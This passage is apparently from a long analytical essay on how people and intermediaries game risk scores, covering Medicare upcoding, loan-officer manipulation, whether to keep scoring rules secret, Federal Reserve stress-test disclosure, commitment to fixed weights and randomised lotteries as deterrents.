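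A model may fail after incentives change for reasons unrelated to that change. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016. Both a standard statistical model and machine learning methods quickly lost accuracy on loans from later years, and this continued after 2008, when the type of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy, which alter how a borrower's details at the time of the loan relate to later default. For instance, a small deposit is less risky when house prices are rising.

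Their result weakens any argument based only on a before-and-after comparison. It casts less doubt on the finding that errors were concentrated among borrowers with little paperwork, which held even while house prices were rising. Lenders' loss of interest in screening probably explains part of the failure in the early 2000s, but how much is uncertain.

### Organisations that report on their own risk

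Members of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, can choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays these plans more for sicker members, so that they have no reason to seek out only healthy ones. It measures sickness with a risk score based on the diagnoses that doctors report. Here a higher score is more profitable, and plans can raise it by getting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, onto the record, a practice called upcoding.

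Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated what the scores of private plan members would have been in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. This separates upcoding from any difference in health between these members and other people. They found that private plans raised the scores by 6% to 16%, costing the government billions of dollars. The patient gains nothing from the extra diagnoses and may not know about them. Scores were highest where doctors owned the insurer, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015). In those plans, the doctors making the diagnoses also shared in the payments.

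A plan can raise its scores with entries that are all true by making sure its doctors record every condition, so the estimate does not mean that 6% to 16% of diagnoses were false. Some of the difference may also come from conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare don't bother to report. *Fraudulently or not, overlooked practice of 'upcoding' costs Medicare billions* (Center for Health Journalism, 2016) reports that much upcoding is probably not legally fraud. Either way, the government pays more for the same patient in a private plan.

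Federal law requires the government to scale down all private plans' scores to allow for upcoding. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Medicare Advantage Upcoding Overpayments Require Attention* cites older estimates by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that private plans' scores were about 8% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. After the scaling, upcoding still added about 2% to payments.

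The difference also varied considerably among plans. A uniform reduction, like a higher cutoff for loans, can't correct for that variation, so it still overpays the plans that upcode most and may underpay those that upcode least. Geruso recommended that the payment formula give less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, which is close to what Hardt and colleagues' procedure does with proxies that are easy to change.

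Bank supervisors have a similar difficulty. Under the international Basel II rules, banks could use their own models of default risk to work out how much capital they had to hold, so a bank that does this calculates its own score and saves money when the risk looks low. Rajan and colleagues warn that market participants can undermine such rules, because the models assume that lenders will keep behaving as they did in the past. A bank may also mislead its supervisor unintentionally. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, managers relied on ratings that their own branch staff had inflated.

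### Discretion over the inputs

Professionals have several advantages over the people they enter data about. An Indonesian family answers the census once every three or four years and never sees its score. The average officer in Berg and colleagues' data handled 43 applications in about two years and asked for 79 ratings, each of which showed what the program would accept. Such professionals can learn how a score behaves even if nobody shows them the formula. After that, each further case takes them little effort, and they may be paid for every one that passes.

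The argument for human discretion depends on people learning how a score works and then gaming it. These studies provide much stronger evidence that intermediaries do this than that applicants do. They also make it harder to tell how many applicants game a score, because one municipal office can alter thousands of records without the families doing anything.

Letting the same intermediaries make the decisions would not obviously help. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Lending increased by 31%, the average loan grew by 15% and the default rate rose by 28%. Officers on the new scheme had more influence over which loans the company approved, but their recommendations contained no more information about the borrowers. An officer paid by volume can misuse the power to approve loans as easily as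 the power to type in debts, and misusing the power to approve doesn't require falsifying anything.

The subprime lenders' judgment was worth having while they expected to keep their loans, because they had reason to look beyond the credit score. They lost that reason when others began to bear the losses. In both cases, the quality of the decision depended on what the person or firm stood to gain or lose, whether or not a formula had the final say.

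Berg and colleagues therefore recommend that banks either stop rewarding volume in this way or put strong checks on what their staff enter. The bank they studied checked the documents behind a random sample of its loans. Its risk-management database also recorded every change its officers made, but its risk managers had rarely used that record.

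## Whether keeping the score secret prevents gaming

Many organisations respond to gaming by keeping their scoring rules secret, assuming people can't game a rule they don't know. Advocates of discretion reply that people find out anyway. In practice, many people know part of a rule, or think they do, and act on it, so the effect of secrecy depends largely on how accurate their guesses are.

### How people learn a secret rule

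Some people learn a rule from insiders, as municipal officials in Colombia did when the national planning agency explained its poverty formula to them. Others guess it from the questions on a form. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that people who are asked for a fact can infer that it will probably count. The Indonesian households that denied owning televisions when census interviewers asked seem to have drawn that conclusion.

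People can also begin to work out a secret rule from its decisions, for example by comparing what several loan applicants put on their forms with which of them got loans. Hardt and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on secrecy when they set out their model of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau.

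How much a person can learn about a secret score depends on how many decisions she sees. Intermediaries such as loan officers handle many cases, so the assumption that scores become known is much more plausible for them than for the people whose data they enter, unless those people pool what they know.

### What happens when people guess

Ghalme and colleagues study a firm that uses Hardt and colleagues' procedure to design its rule to withstand gaming, but keeps the rule secret. Each applicant infers a rule from some earlier applications and their outcomes, then changes her record to satisfy the rule she has inferred. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when it keeps the rule secret minus its error rate if it had published the same rule.

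If applicants guess a secret cutoff slightly wrong, the lender can make many wrong decisions. Take the earlier example in which gaming is equally hard for everyone. The lender wants borrowers with true scores of at least 0.6, any applicant can raise her score by up to 0.2, and the lender has set the cutoff at 0.8 to allow for this. If it publishes the cutoff, it makes no mistakes. Now suppose it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe it is 0.78. Applicants who can reach 0.78 stop there, just short of the real cutoff, and those between 0.78 and 0.8 do nothing because they think they already pass. The lender then refuses every good borrower with a true score between 0.6 and 0.8. With equal numbers of applicants at every score, that is a fifth of all applicants, although their guess was off by only 0.02.

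| Secret cutoff | Cutoff applicants believe in | Lender's mistakes | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 | Refuses good borrowers from 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | Refuses good borrowers from 0.6 to 0.62 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | None | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | Accepts bad risks from 0.42 to 0.6 | 18% |

The last two rows show a lender that makes no allowance for gaming. Secrecy works perfectly for this lender if applicants aim too low or don't respond at all, and Ghalme and colleagues accept that the price of opacity can be negative. But the lender doesn't know which row applies. Publishing the rule would let it predict how people will respond, and it loses that advantage by hiding the rule. If it knew what applicants believed the rule to be, it could design the rule around those beliefs.

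Ghalme and colleagues tested how much accuracy a lender might lose by keeping its rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American site where people lend to one another. They simulated borrowers who could change six facts about themselves, such as how much of their card limit they used. When each borrower had seen only a few earlier decisions, the secret rule was about nine percentage points less accurate than the same rule published. When each had seen 4,096, far more than a real borrower is likely to see, the secret rule was still about four points less accurate.

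Much of this harm fell on qualified people. Among simulated borrowers who had seen few decisions, the secret rule refused about half of the qualified people whom the published version would have accepted. Prosper's records also show users' contacts, so the researchers could follow individual users who learned from them. One user would have got a loan with her original record, but the site had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and was refused. Another had few contacts and wrongly concluded that qualifying wasn't worth it. Secrecy can therefore make gaming more unfair, since people with well-informed friends do better.

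The experiment is limited because the researchers simulated the borrowers' responses and judged decisions against the site's own risk ratings, not against repayment. Their firm also raises its cutoff as if everyone knew the rule, which is odd because it tries to keep the rule secret. A firm that trusted the rule to stay secret would set a lower cutoff and refuse fewer good borrowers, but it would accept more bad risks if the rule leaked.

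Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who know only past rules, like students who look up last year's admission cutoff. The decision-maker keeps revising its rule, and applicants respond to an average of the old ones, giving recent rules more weight. Shao and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of mistakes can be many times higher than if the decision-maker had announced each rule. The increase depends partly on how long people remember. If each rule carries 90% of the weight of the one after it, the number of mistakes can rise by a factor on the order of ten. This is a bound for the most unfavourable sequence of applicants, and a real lender might see no such increase. The result also depends on the rule changing, since applicants who knew last year's cutoff would already know this year's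 if the rule were fixed.

### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also publish part of its rule and withhold the rest. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which uncertainty about the rule removes every error. Scores run from 0 to 2, and only people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per unit. The best published cutoff is 2, the top of the scale, but everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it for no more than acceptance is worth, so the rule is right about only 55% of people.

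Now suppose that the real cutoff is 2, but applicants know only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.1, so people who have raised their scores to 1.8 stop there. For people who start above 1.9, reaching 2 costs less than 0.1 and is worthwhile. The lender now accepts exactly the qualified people.

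The lender in this example doesn't lie, but it relies on applicants assigning a 90% probability to a cutoff it isn't using. Everyone who paid to reach 1.8 is refused, and once they share their results, later applicants will know better. Cohen and colleagues show that working out the best amount to reveal can be computationally intractable, even for a lender that knows exactly what applicants believe.

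In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker announce several possible rules and use one of them. An employer might say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate who wants to be sure of passing must prepare for both. On artificial data built to illustrate the idea, a published rule that accounted for gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing three possible rules without revealing which was real raised this to 99.2%. Partial disclosure usually gave the best results, but the people were again simulated, and in this case they acted only when they were certain to pass.

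Partial disclosure may also narrow the gap between people who can change their records easily and people who can't. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) finds that the gap is often smallest at intermediate levels of transparency, provided people treat what they are told as uncertain. If they treat a vague description as exact, those who can change their records easily can end up worse off, because they put a lot of effort into changes that barely affect their scores.

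None of these models shows how much a real lender should reveal, because the answer depends on what applicants believe and how they handle uncertainty. A field experiment in Kenya measured the loss from publishing a formula, and is better evidence on that point than any of the simulations.

### What gaming requires

Cofone and Strandburg ask when disclosure would cause harm. They reject the general claim that people will game any rule they can see. They argue that harmful gaming occurs only when the proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people can alter it by giving up less than a more favorable decision is worth to them, and the alteration leads to a wrong decision.

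Many proxies fail the second condition. A job applicant who is five foot one can't make herself taller when she learns that an employer prefers tall people, though she can dispute whether height matters. A drug smuggler who learns that police look out for last-minute tickets bought with cash could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but cash leaves fewer traces and smuggling may not allow that much notice. Complicated formulas are even harder to game, since a person may have to change many facts together to change the score.

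An alteration also does no harm if it is a real improvement. More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg argue that even deception can correct a mistake. Suppose a parole board wants to detain only people who are likely to be violent, but uses a formula that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner lowers her score by hiding a drug addiction. If she is likely to be rearrested for drugs but not for violence, the board releases someone it would want to release.

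The parole formula also shows how much an agency can reveal without helping anyone game the score. The formula takes records from various sources, turns them into facts such as the number of earlier arrests, combines these into a predicted chance of rearrest, and treats that chance as a measure of the danger of violence. Prisoners can't affect the choice of rearrest as the outcome, so publishing that choice carries little risk, and it lets the public object that rearrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Naming the data sources is usually safe too, and lets people correct errors. Listing the facts used gives limited help to someone who doesn't know their weights. The weights are the most useful to someone who wants to game the score, and Cofone and Strandburg would withhold them where the danger of gaming is real.

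They also distrust the people who ask for secrecy. An agency whose formula relies on loose proxies has a legitimate reason to hide it, because those proxies are the easiest to game, and a self-serving reason, because they are the most embarrassing to reveal. Secrecy removes the pressure to look for better proxies. It can also hide bias, and it keeps honest applicants from learning what would make them eligible.

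Their argument is too optimistic about third parties. They expect false entries to be uncommon because decision-makers can take data from third parties, whom applicants can't easily influence, but in Colombia and at the European bank the third parties made most of the suspicious changes. Colombia's formula was complex, but that didn't protect it from officials who knew how it worked. These cases still don't support hiding a score from the public, because if the staff who enter the data can learn the formula, secrecy protects only against applicants, who are less likely to manipulate the score.

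### Tax audits and welfare fraud

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, uses a secret formula to score tax returns and help choose which to audit. According to Cofone and Strandburg, it refuses to tell taxpayers their own scores, and judges have accepted that releasing them could help people avoid an audit. Under Section 6103 of the tax code, no law can force the government to disclose its standards for selecting returns if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

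Tax audits meet Cofone and Strandburg's conditions more easily than most settings do. Taxpayers supply many of the figures on a return, changing one takes a moment, and a successful change lets an evader avoid an audit. Disclosure could also encourage evasion by people who don't adjust their returns to suit the formula. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that if people learn which groups the IRS concentrates on, those outside them will cheat more because they feel safe. Secrecy is also easier to maintain, since a taxpayer who avoids an audit learns little about why.

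The argument applies better to the weights and cutoffs than to everything else. For example, taxpayers cannot alter the IRS's choice between looking for the largest sums of unpaid tax and looking for the returns most likely to contain any error. By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, the IRS could publish that choice at little risk, and people could then argue about who gets audited.

The Dutch government used a similar defence for SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to them, and it did not give the court the means to check the model. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human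 Rights. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. It was also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, since the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods and nobody outside could test it for discrimination.

The court did not decide whether people would have gamed SyRI. A government can be right about gaming and still lose in court if secrecy prevents anyone from checking how it treats people. The Dutch state might have reduced this problem by showing the model to judges or independent auditors while keeping it from the public.

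### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its models use a bank's loans, investments and income to project its losses in an imaginary crisis. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The models therefore work as a risk score, and large sums depend on it because a bank that looks safer can operate with less capital.

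The Federal Reserve had already described the structure of its models and their main variables. In October 2025 it proposed to publish nearly everything else, including the equations and coefficients, and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. Its staff argued in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) that publication would make the Federal Reserve more accountable and give people confidence that the tests were fair. They said it would also let academics and analysts find faults in the models, banks plan their capital without unpleasant surprises, and investors judge banks' risks better. They conceded that banks might all come to rely on the same model, and that consultation might delay changes while risks built up in areas the test treated lightly.

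Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expects them to adjust their balance sheets to look safer on the test date and to take out temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks favour the same leniently treated assets, the test could create a new danger for the whole system. Barr also expects banks to object only to the features that raise their capital requirements, so each round of comments will lower those requirements.

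He also complained that the Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how far this would lower capital. Barr separately calculated that the Board's changes to three sets of models would raise projected capital by about $115 billion, or roughly one percentage point of the banks' capital ratios. The staff expected other changes to offset this, which Barr doubted. The $115 billion is the effect of more lenient models and does not measure how banks respond to publication.

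Banks meet Cofone and Strandburg's conditions more clearly than almost anyone. They employ specialists, face the test repeatedly, can rearrange their holdings quickly, and gain a great deal from a small change in the result. But these advantages also make secrecy less effective against them, since they have years of results from which to infer how the models work. Banks would learn most from publication where past results are least informative, such as in the treatment of assets that few banks yet hold.

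Barr's argument about timing is harder to answer. He wanted the Federal Reserve to ask for comments on whether to disclose its models before it disclosed them. It could have kept the models secret for another year and published them later, but it can't take the details back once they are public.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models before calculating new requirements. On 30 September the Board voted 6-1 to adopt the changes (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. Starting in 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's results over two years, which it expects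 will help halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks have not yet faced new requirements calculated from the published models, so Barr's prediction remains untested.

### Explaining credit scores

European law is also moving towards disclosure. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data had been used and how. A company might meet this requirement by showing how different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complicated formula. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then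 decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of this kind is equally useful to people who want to improve and people who want to game the score. Each explanation describes the rule only for records similar to the recipient's own, which limits the damage, but volunteers who pooled enough explanations could reconstruct much more of it. The ruling therefore supports the premise that scores become at least partly known.

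SCHUFA went further in 2025, when it announced a simpler score, based on twelve published criteria, that consumers can work out themselves. Some of the criteria, such as how long a person has had a bank account, are hard to change quickly, while others, such as the number of recent credit applications, are easier to change. The new score could eventually provide a good test of the gaming argument. Rising scores alone would not show gaming, since borrowers may actually have become more creditworthy. Researchers would need to see whether borrowers with a given score default more often than before, which they can't do yet because the score is too new to have a long record of defaults.

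### Secrecy in human judgment

A loan officer who decides by experience also applies a rule that applicants can't see, and she may not be able to state it herself. Moving a decision from a secret formula to an official therefore doesn't make the process more open. Applicants will still guess at what she likes, and those who know her earlier customers will guess better. Ghalme and colleagues' account of guessing doesn't depend on a computer applying the rule.

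Human judges have two advantages against gaming that don't require them to hide their reasons. A trick that fools one official may not fool the next, and, as Cofone and Strandburg note, a human judge can spot gaming. An interviewer who notices that every candidate now wears a suit can stop giving credit for it, whereas a formula keeps giving credit until someone revises it.

Some critics of the stress tests want supervisors to have more discretion. 鲍 quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, who thinks the central bank should stop using the tests to set capital requirements. He would have supervisors use them flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. Banks would then have no published coefficient to exploit, but it would be harder for them to tell whether a supervisor had treated them like their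 rivals, and for outsiders to tell whether the supervisor had been too lenient.

The objections to secret scores apply at least as strongly to unwritten judgment. An applicant who doesn't know why a loan officer refused her can't learn how to qualify, and a court can't easily check whether the officer treats similar people alike. The owner of a secret formula can show it to a judge or run it on thousands of test cases, but an officer can only give reasons, which may not be her real ones. The right that the Court of Justice upheld in 2025 applies to automated decisions, so a European lender that genuinely leaves its decisions to loan officers may owe its customers less of an explanation than one that relies on a score.

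## Whether to adapt, to be unpredictable or to commit

An interviewer who stops giving credit for suits once every candidate wears one has adapted to gaming. Supporters of discretion count this as one of its main strengths, and add that people can't easily prepare for a judge whose reactions they can't predict. A formula can also adapt and be unpredictable. A lender, for example, can refit its formula every month and deliberately add randomness. Bambauer and Zarsky describe automated scoring as a cycle in which people change their behaviour to suit an algorithm, prompting corrections to it. The case for a human judge therefore depends on whether adaptation and unpredictability reduce gaming, and on whether officials are better at them than a formula.

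### The temptation to refit

Suppose a lender uses each applicant's credit record to set her credit limit, and wants the limit to match how good a borrower she is. Once the lender adopts a formula, applicants start gaming it, so the lender collects new data and refits the formula. Applicants respond to the new formula, and the lender refits again. Eventually the lender may reach a fixed point, a formula that already best fits the behaviour it provokes, so refitting changes nothing.

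Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that the lender can usually do better than the fixed point by committing to a rule, which means setting it in advance and keeping to it even when later data favor changing it. The better rule gives the record less weight than the data seem to justify.

Their model uses these quantities:

- η (eta) is what the applicant's record would show if the lender ignored it. This is the quality the lender wants to know.
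- γ (gamma) is her gaming ability, or how strongly she changes her record in response to a given reward.
- m is how easily everyone's record can change. It also rises with the stakes.
- β (beta) is the weight the lender gives to the record, and β₀ is a constant it adds.
- x is the record the lender sees, and y is the credit limit it sets.

The applicant's record and her limit are then

x = η + mβγ

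y = βx + β₀

and the lender's loss is the average of (y − η)², the squared distance between the limit she gets and the limit she should get. The constant corrects for the average amount of gaming, so only differences in gaming ability cause errors. This matches the earlier result that a lender can allow for gaming when it costs everyone the same.

Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are unrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loss is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The (1 − β)² comes from giving too little credit for real quality, since a good borrower gets only a fraction β of what she deserves. The β⁴ comes from rewarding gaming, and it grows quickly with β because a higher weight makes people change their records more and also makes each change count for more. For example, an applicant of average quality with a gaming ability of 1 raises her record by 1 when the weight is 1, and gets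 a limit that is 1 too high. When the weight is 0.59, she raises her record by 0.59 and her limit is only 0.35 too high.

A naive lender fits its formula to data from before anyone gamed it, which gives a weight of 1. The table shows what happens as this lender refits the formula, and compares the result with the best committed rule.

| Rule | Weight on the record | Loss once people respond | Weight that best fits the new data |
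|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the record | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| First refit | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Second refit | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Third refit | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The weights of 0.68, 0.59 and 0.74 are Frankel and Kartik's own, and the other figures are calculated from their model. The naive rule does no better than giving everyone the same limit. Refitting then alternates between too little weight and too much before it settles at 0.68. The third refit happens to come very close to the best rule, but the lender cannot know this, and refitting to the new data moves the weight away again.

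Reducing the weight slightly from the fixed point adds very little to the lender's loss at first, because the fixed point already makes the best use of the existing records. The lower weight also gives people less reason to game the score, so the records become more informative. With the best use of the records, the loss is 0.32 at the fixed point but would be only 0.26 at a weight of 0.59. The committed lender has a loss of 0.29 at that weight because it deliberately makes less than full use of the records.

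Because of this gap between 0.29 and 0.26, a judge who is free to reconsider each case will find it hard to commit to a weight of 0.59. People facing that weight have gamed only a little, so the best weight for their records is 0.74. A judge who looks at a strong record and decides that the rule is too cautious is right about that applicant. If she acts on this once and nobody finds out, her decisions improve. But if future applicants come to expect a weight of 0.74, they will game more, and the loss will rise to 0.37. Further corrections, each sensible given the records at the time, lead back towards the fixed point.

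Competition has a similar effect. A bank that doesn't make full use of credit records will lose out to rivals that do, so Frankel and Kartik expect a market with many lenders to end up at the fixed point. They suggest a government could improve on this by intervening. A tax authority or central bank can commit more easily because it has no competitors, although it may face political pressure to change its rules.

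### How much commitment is worth

This argument counts against constant refitting, but it does not show that fixed scores generally beat adaptive judges. Frankel and Kartik compare the fixed point with the best commitment, but many real scores are closer to the naive rule, because their designers fitted them to old data and made no allowance for gaming. Adaptation does much better than a naive rule. In the example, it reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, about 96% of the improvement that the best committed rule would bring. If records were easier to change, with m at 1.5, the naive rule would have a loss of 2.25, and the lender would do much better to ignore the record.

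Commitment matters more when good borrowers are bad at gaming. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. In the most extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

The result can also reverse, for example if a college values the ability to prepare for a test because it helps students later. With m = 1 and unrelated traits, if this ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for, the college should give the test more weight than it has at the fixed point. The model covers only rules that add up weighted facts, and its only criterion is the accuracy of decisions. A government that also cares about the effort people waste on gaming should choose an even lower weight.

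Adapting works better than keeping a naive score, which is a reason to update the score, but updating doesn't require a human judge. A lender that refits its formula every year can use the repayment records of all its customers. The average loan officer at the European bank described earlier would have seen only a few defaults in two years. An officer may notice a new trick before any defaults appear, as the interviewer noticed the suits, but she has much less evidence about how far to adjust.

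### Who moves first

How quickly a decision-maker adapts also affects how people respond. Models of strategic classification usually assume that the decision-maker moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write messages that will get past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, messages that get past only the current filter are of little use. Spammers do better with messages that will still get through after the filter has reacted, so in effect they move first.

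Some ride-hailing drivers have similarly arranged to log off together so that the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, then logged back on. The algorithm's speed didn't prevent gaming, because the drivers had learned to exploit how it reacted.

Reacting quickly can still be good for both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can all shift their records by up to a fixed amount. If that limit is 1 or less, it makes no difference who moves first. If the limit is 2 and the true link between record and outcome is 1, gaming adds 0.40 to the decision-maker's loss and people gain 0.40 when the decision-maker moves first. When people move first and the decision-maker reacts, gaming adds only 0.25 to the loss and people gain 0.50. They shift their records by 1 instead of 2, because they know the decision-maker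 would respond to a bigger shift by cutting the record's weight enough to leave them worse off.

Unlike in Frankel and Kartik's model, committing to a lower weight would not help here, because people facing a fixed rule shift their records as far as they can whatever the weight. The example also leaves out an easy remedy. Everyone's record shifts by the same amount, so the decision-maker could cancel the shift by lowering a constant in the formula, as the lender did earlier by raising its cutoff, but this formula has no constant. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no predictions in which only unqualified people game. Their evidence for how the two sides reach these outcomes comes from simulations.

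The benefit also depends on people acting as a group. The drivers could influence the algorithm because many of them logged off at once. One borrower can't change a lender's next formula, so she has no reason to hold back. Applicants for loans, benefits or parole usually act alone, so the model applies better to organised groups or to large banks facing a supervisor. A human judge is also unlikely to adapt faster than the people being judged. A spam filter gets new data within hours, but a lender may wait a year or more to find out whether its borrowers default, whether a person or a formula approved the loans.

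### Whether noise deters gaming

The other claimed strength of human judges is that they are hard to predict. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that organisations should reduce noise, meaning unwanted differences between judgments of similar cases, but they consider the objection that some noise deters gaming. People can get around a clear rule by doing something it doesn't quite cover that causes the same harm. Tax specialists disagree about whether tax law should be precise, so that similar taxpayers pay the same, or somewhat vague, so that clever taxpayers can't plan around it. A company that bans "wrongdoing" without defining it will punish similar conduct inconsistently, but one that bans only the offences it lists will have to tolerate other bad behaviour.

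Kahneman and colleagues accept that evasion may sometimes justify tolerating noise, but they argue that reducing noise is better when there is a lot of it and little evasion. They also point out that an organisation can reduce noise without precise rules, for example by combining the judgments of several people.

They are less convinced that uncertain punishments deter people. A 50% chance of a $5,000 fine costs the same on average as a certain fine of $2,500. People who dislike risk will fear the uncertain fine more, but people who enjoy risk will fear it less. An authority that wants more deterrence could instead raise the certain fine, which would also treat offenders equally.

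That reply works for fines because an authority can usually increase them. A lender can't increase its penalty in the same way, because the most it can do to an unqualified applicant is refuse her the loan. In this setting, randomness can achieve something that no fixed cutoff can.

### Designed lotteries

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts only people with a score of 2, the unqualified applicants all raise their scores and everyone is accepted. This rule is right about only half of the applicants, and so is accepting or refusing everyone from the start.

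Now suppose the decision-maker accepts everyone with a score of 2 and a random half of those with a score of 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 increases the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The decision-maker is right about all of the qualified people and half of the others, or 75% overall. The rule works even if the decision-maker publishes the odds.

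The same idea works in the earlier lending example, in which good borrowers have true scores of at least 0.6, a loan is worth 1, and raising a score costs everyone 5 per unit. The lender could refuse everyone below 0.5, accept everyone above 0.7, and let the chance of acceptance rise steadily in between. Within that range, raising a score by 0.1 would increase an applicant's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points, which is worth half the value of the loan, but it would also cost her that much. If people who break even would still raise their scores, the lender can make the chance rise slightly more slowly. The next table compares this lottery with fixed cutoffs, assuming equal numbers of applicants at every true score.

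| Rule | Applicants wrongly decided | Average spending by good borrowers, as a share of the loan's value |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.6 | 20% | none |
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 10% | about 6% |
| Cutoff of 0.8 | none | 25% |
| Lottery between 0.5 and 0.7 | 5% | none |

The lottery is less accurate than the cutoff of 0.8, but good borrowers no longer have to waste money to qualify. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that, for a broad class of costs, if a decision-maker cares about both accuracy and what qualified people spend on gaming, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to game.

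Lotteries can help more when some people can game more easily than others. In the earlier example with two equal groups, whose gaming costs were 2.5 and 10 per unit, every cutoff from 0.7 to 1.0 made errors on 15% of applicants. A lottery in which the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at 0.4 to certainty at 0.8 gives neither group a reason to game. It makes errors on 10% of applicants, split equally between the groups. Under a fixed cutoff, the lender loses information because people differ in gaming ability, and the lottery recovers some of it.

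Like Frankel and Kartik's lower weight, the lottery discourages gaming by reducing what an applicant gains from each extra point. The effect depends little on surprise, since applicants know the odds exactly.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study lotteries over whole rules. They point out that the best lottery can never be less accurate than the best fixed rule, because the decision-maker can always give that rule a probability of 100%. They prove that a lottery is strictly better if the best fixed rule makes some errors and there are at least two equally good rules that people can't game with the same response. For example, a lender might predict repayment equally well from payment history or from savings. If it draws one of these at random for each applicant, an applicant has to game both, or game one and risk the lender drawing the other.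 Geary and Gouk call the second condition "not unrealistic", but they don't test a lottery on real people.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes between people who know only the odds of each rule when they respond and people who already know which rule the decision-maker has drawn. This difference matters because applicants who learn that this month's rule will use savings can prepare for it as they would for any published rule.

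### Keeping to a lottery

A lottery is hard to sustain because the lender has a reason to drop it once nobody games. At that point the lender sees everyone's true score and could make perfect decisions by accepting everyone at 0.6 or above. To keep the lottery, it would have to reject at random some applicants with a score of 0.65, even though it knows they are good borrowers. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker can do better still by abandoning it after people have responded. People who expect the lender to do this will start gaming again.

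Legal rules may also require the same outcome for people with identical records. The lottery is also weaker when there are several decision-makers. An applicant with a 50% chance at each of three lenders has an 87.5% chance of getting a loan from at least one, so the lenders would need to coordinate their odds.

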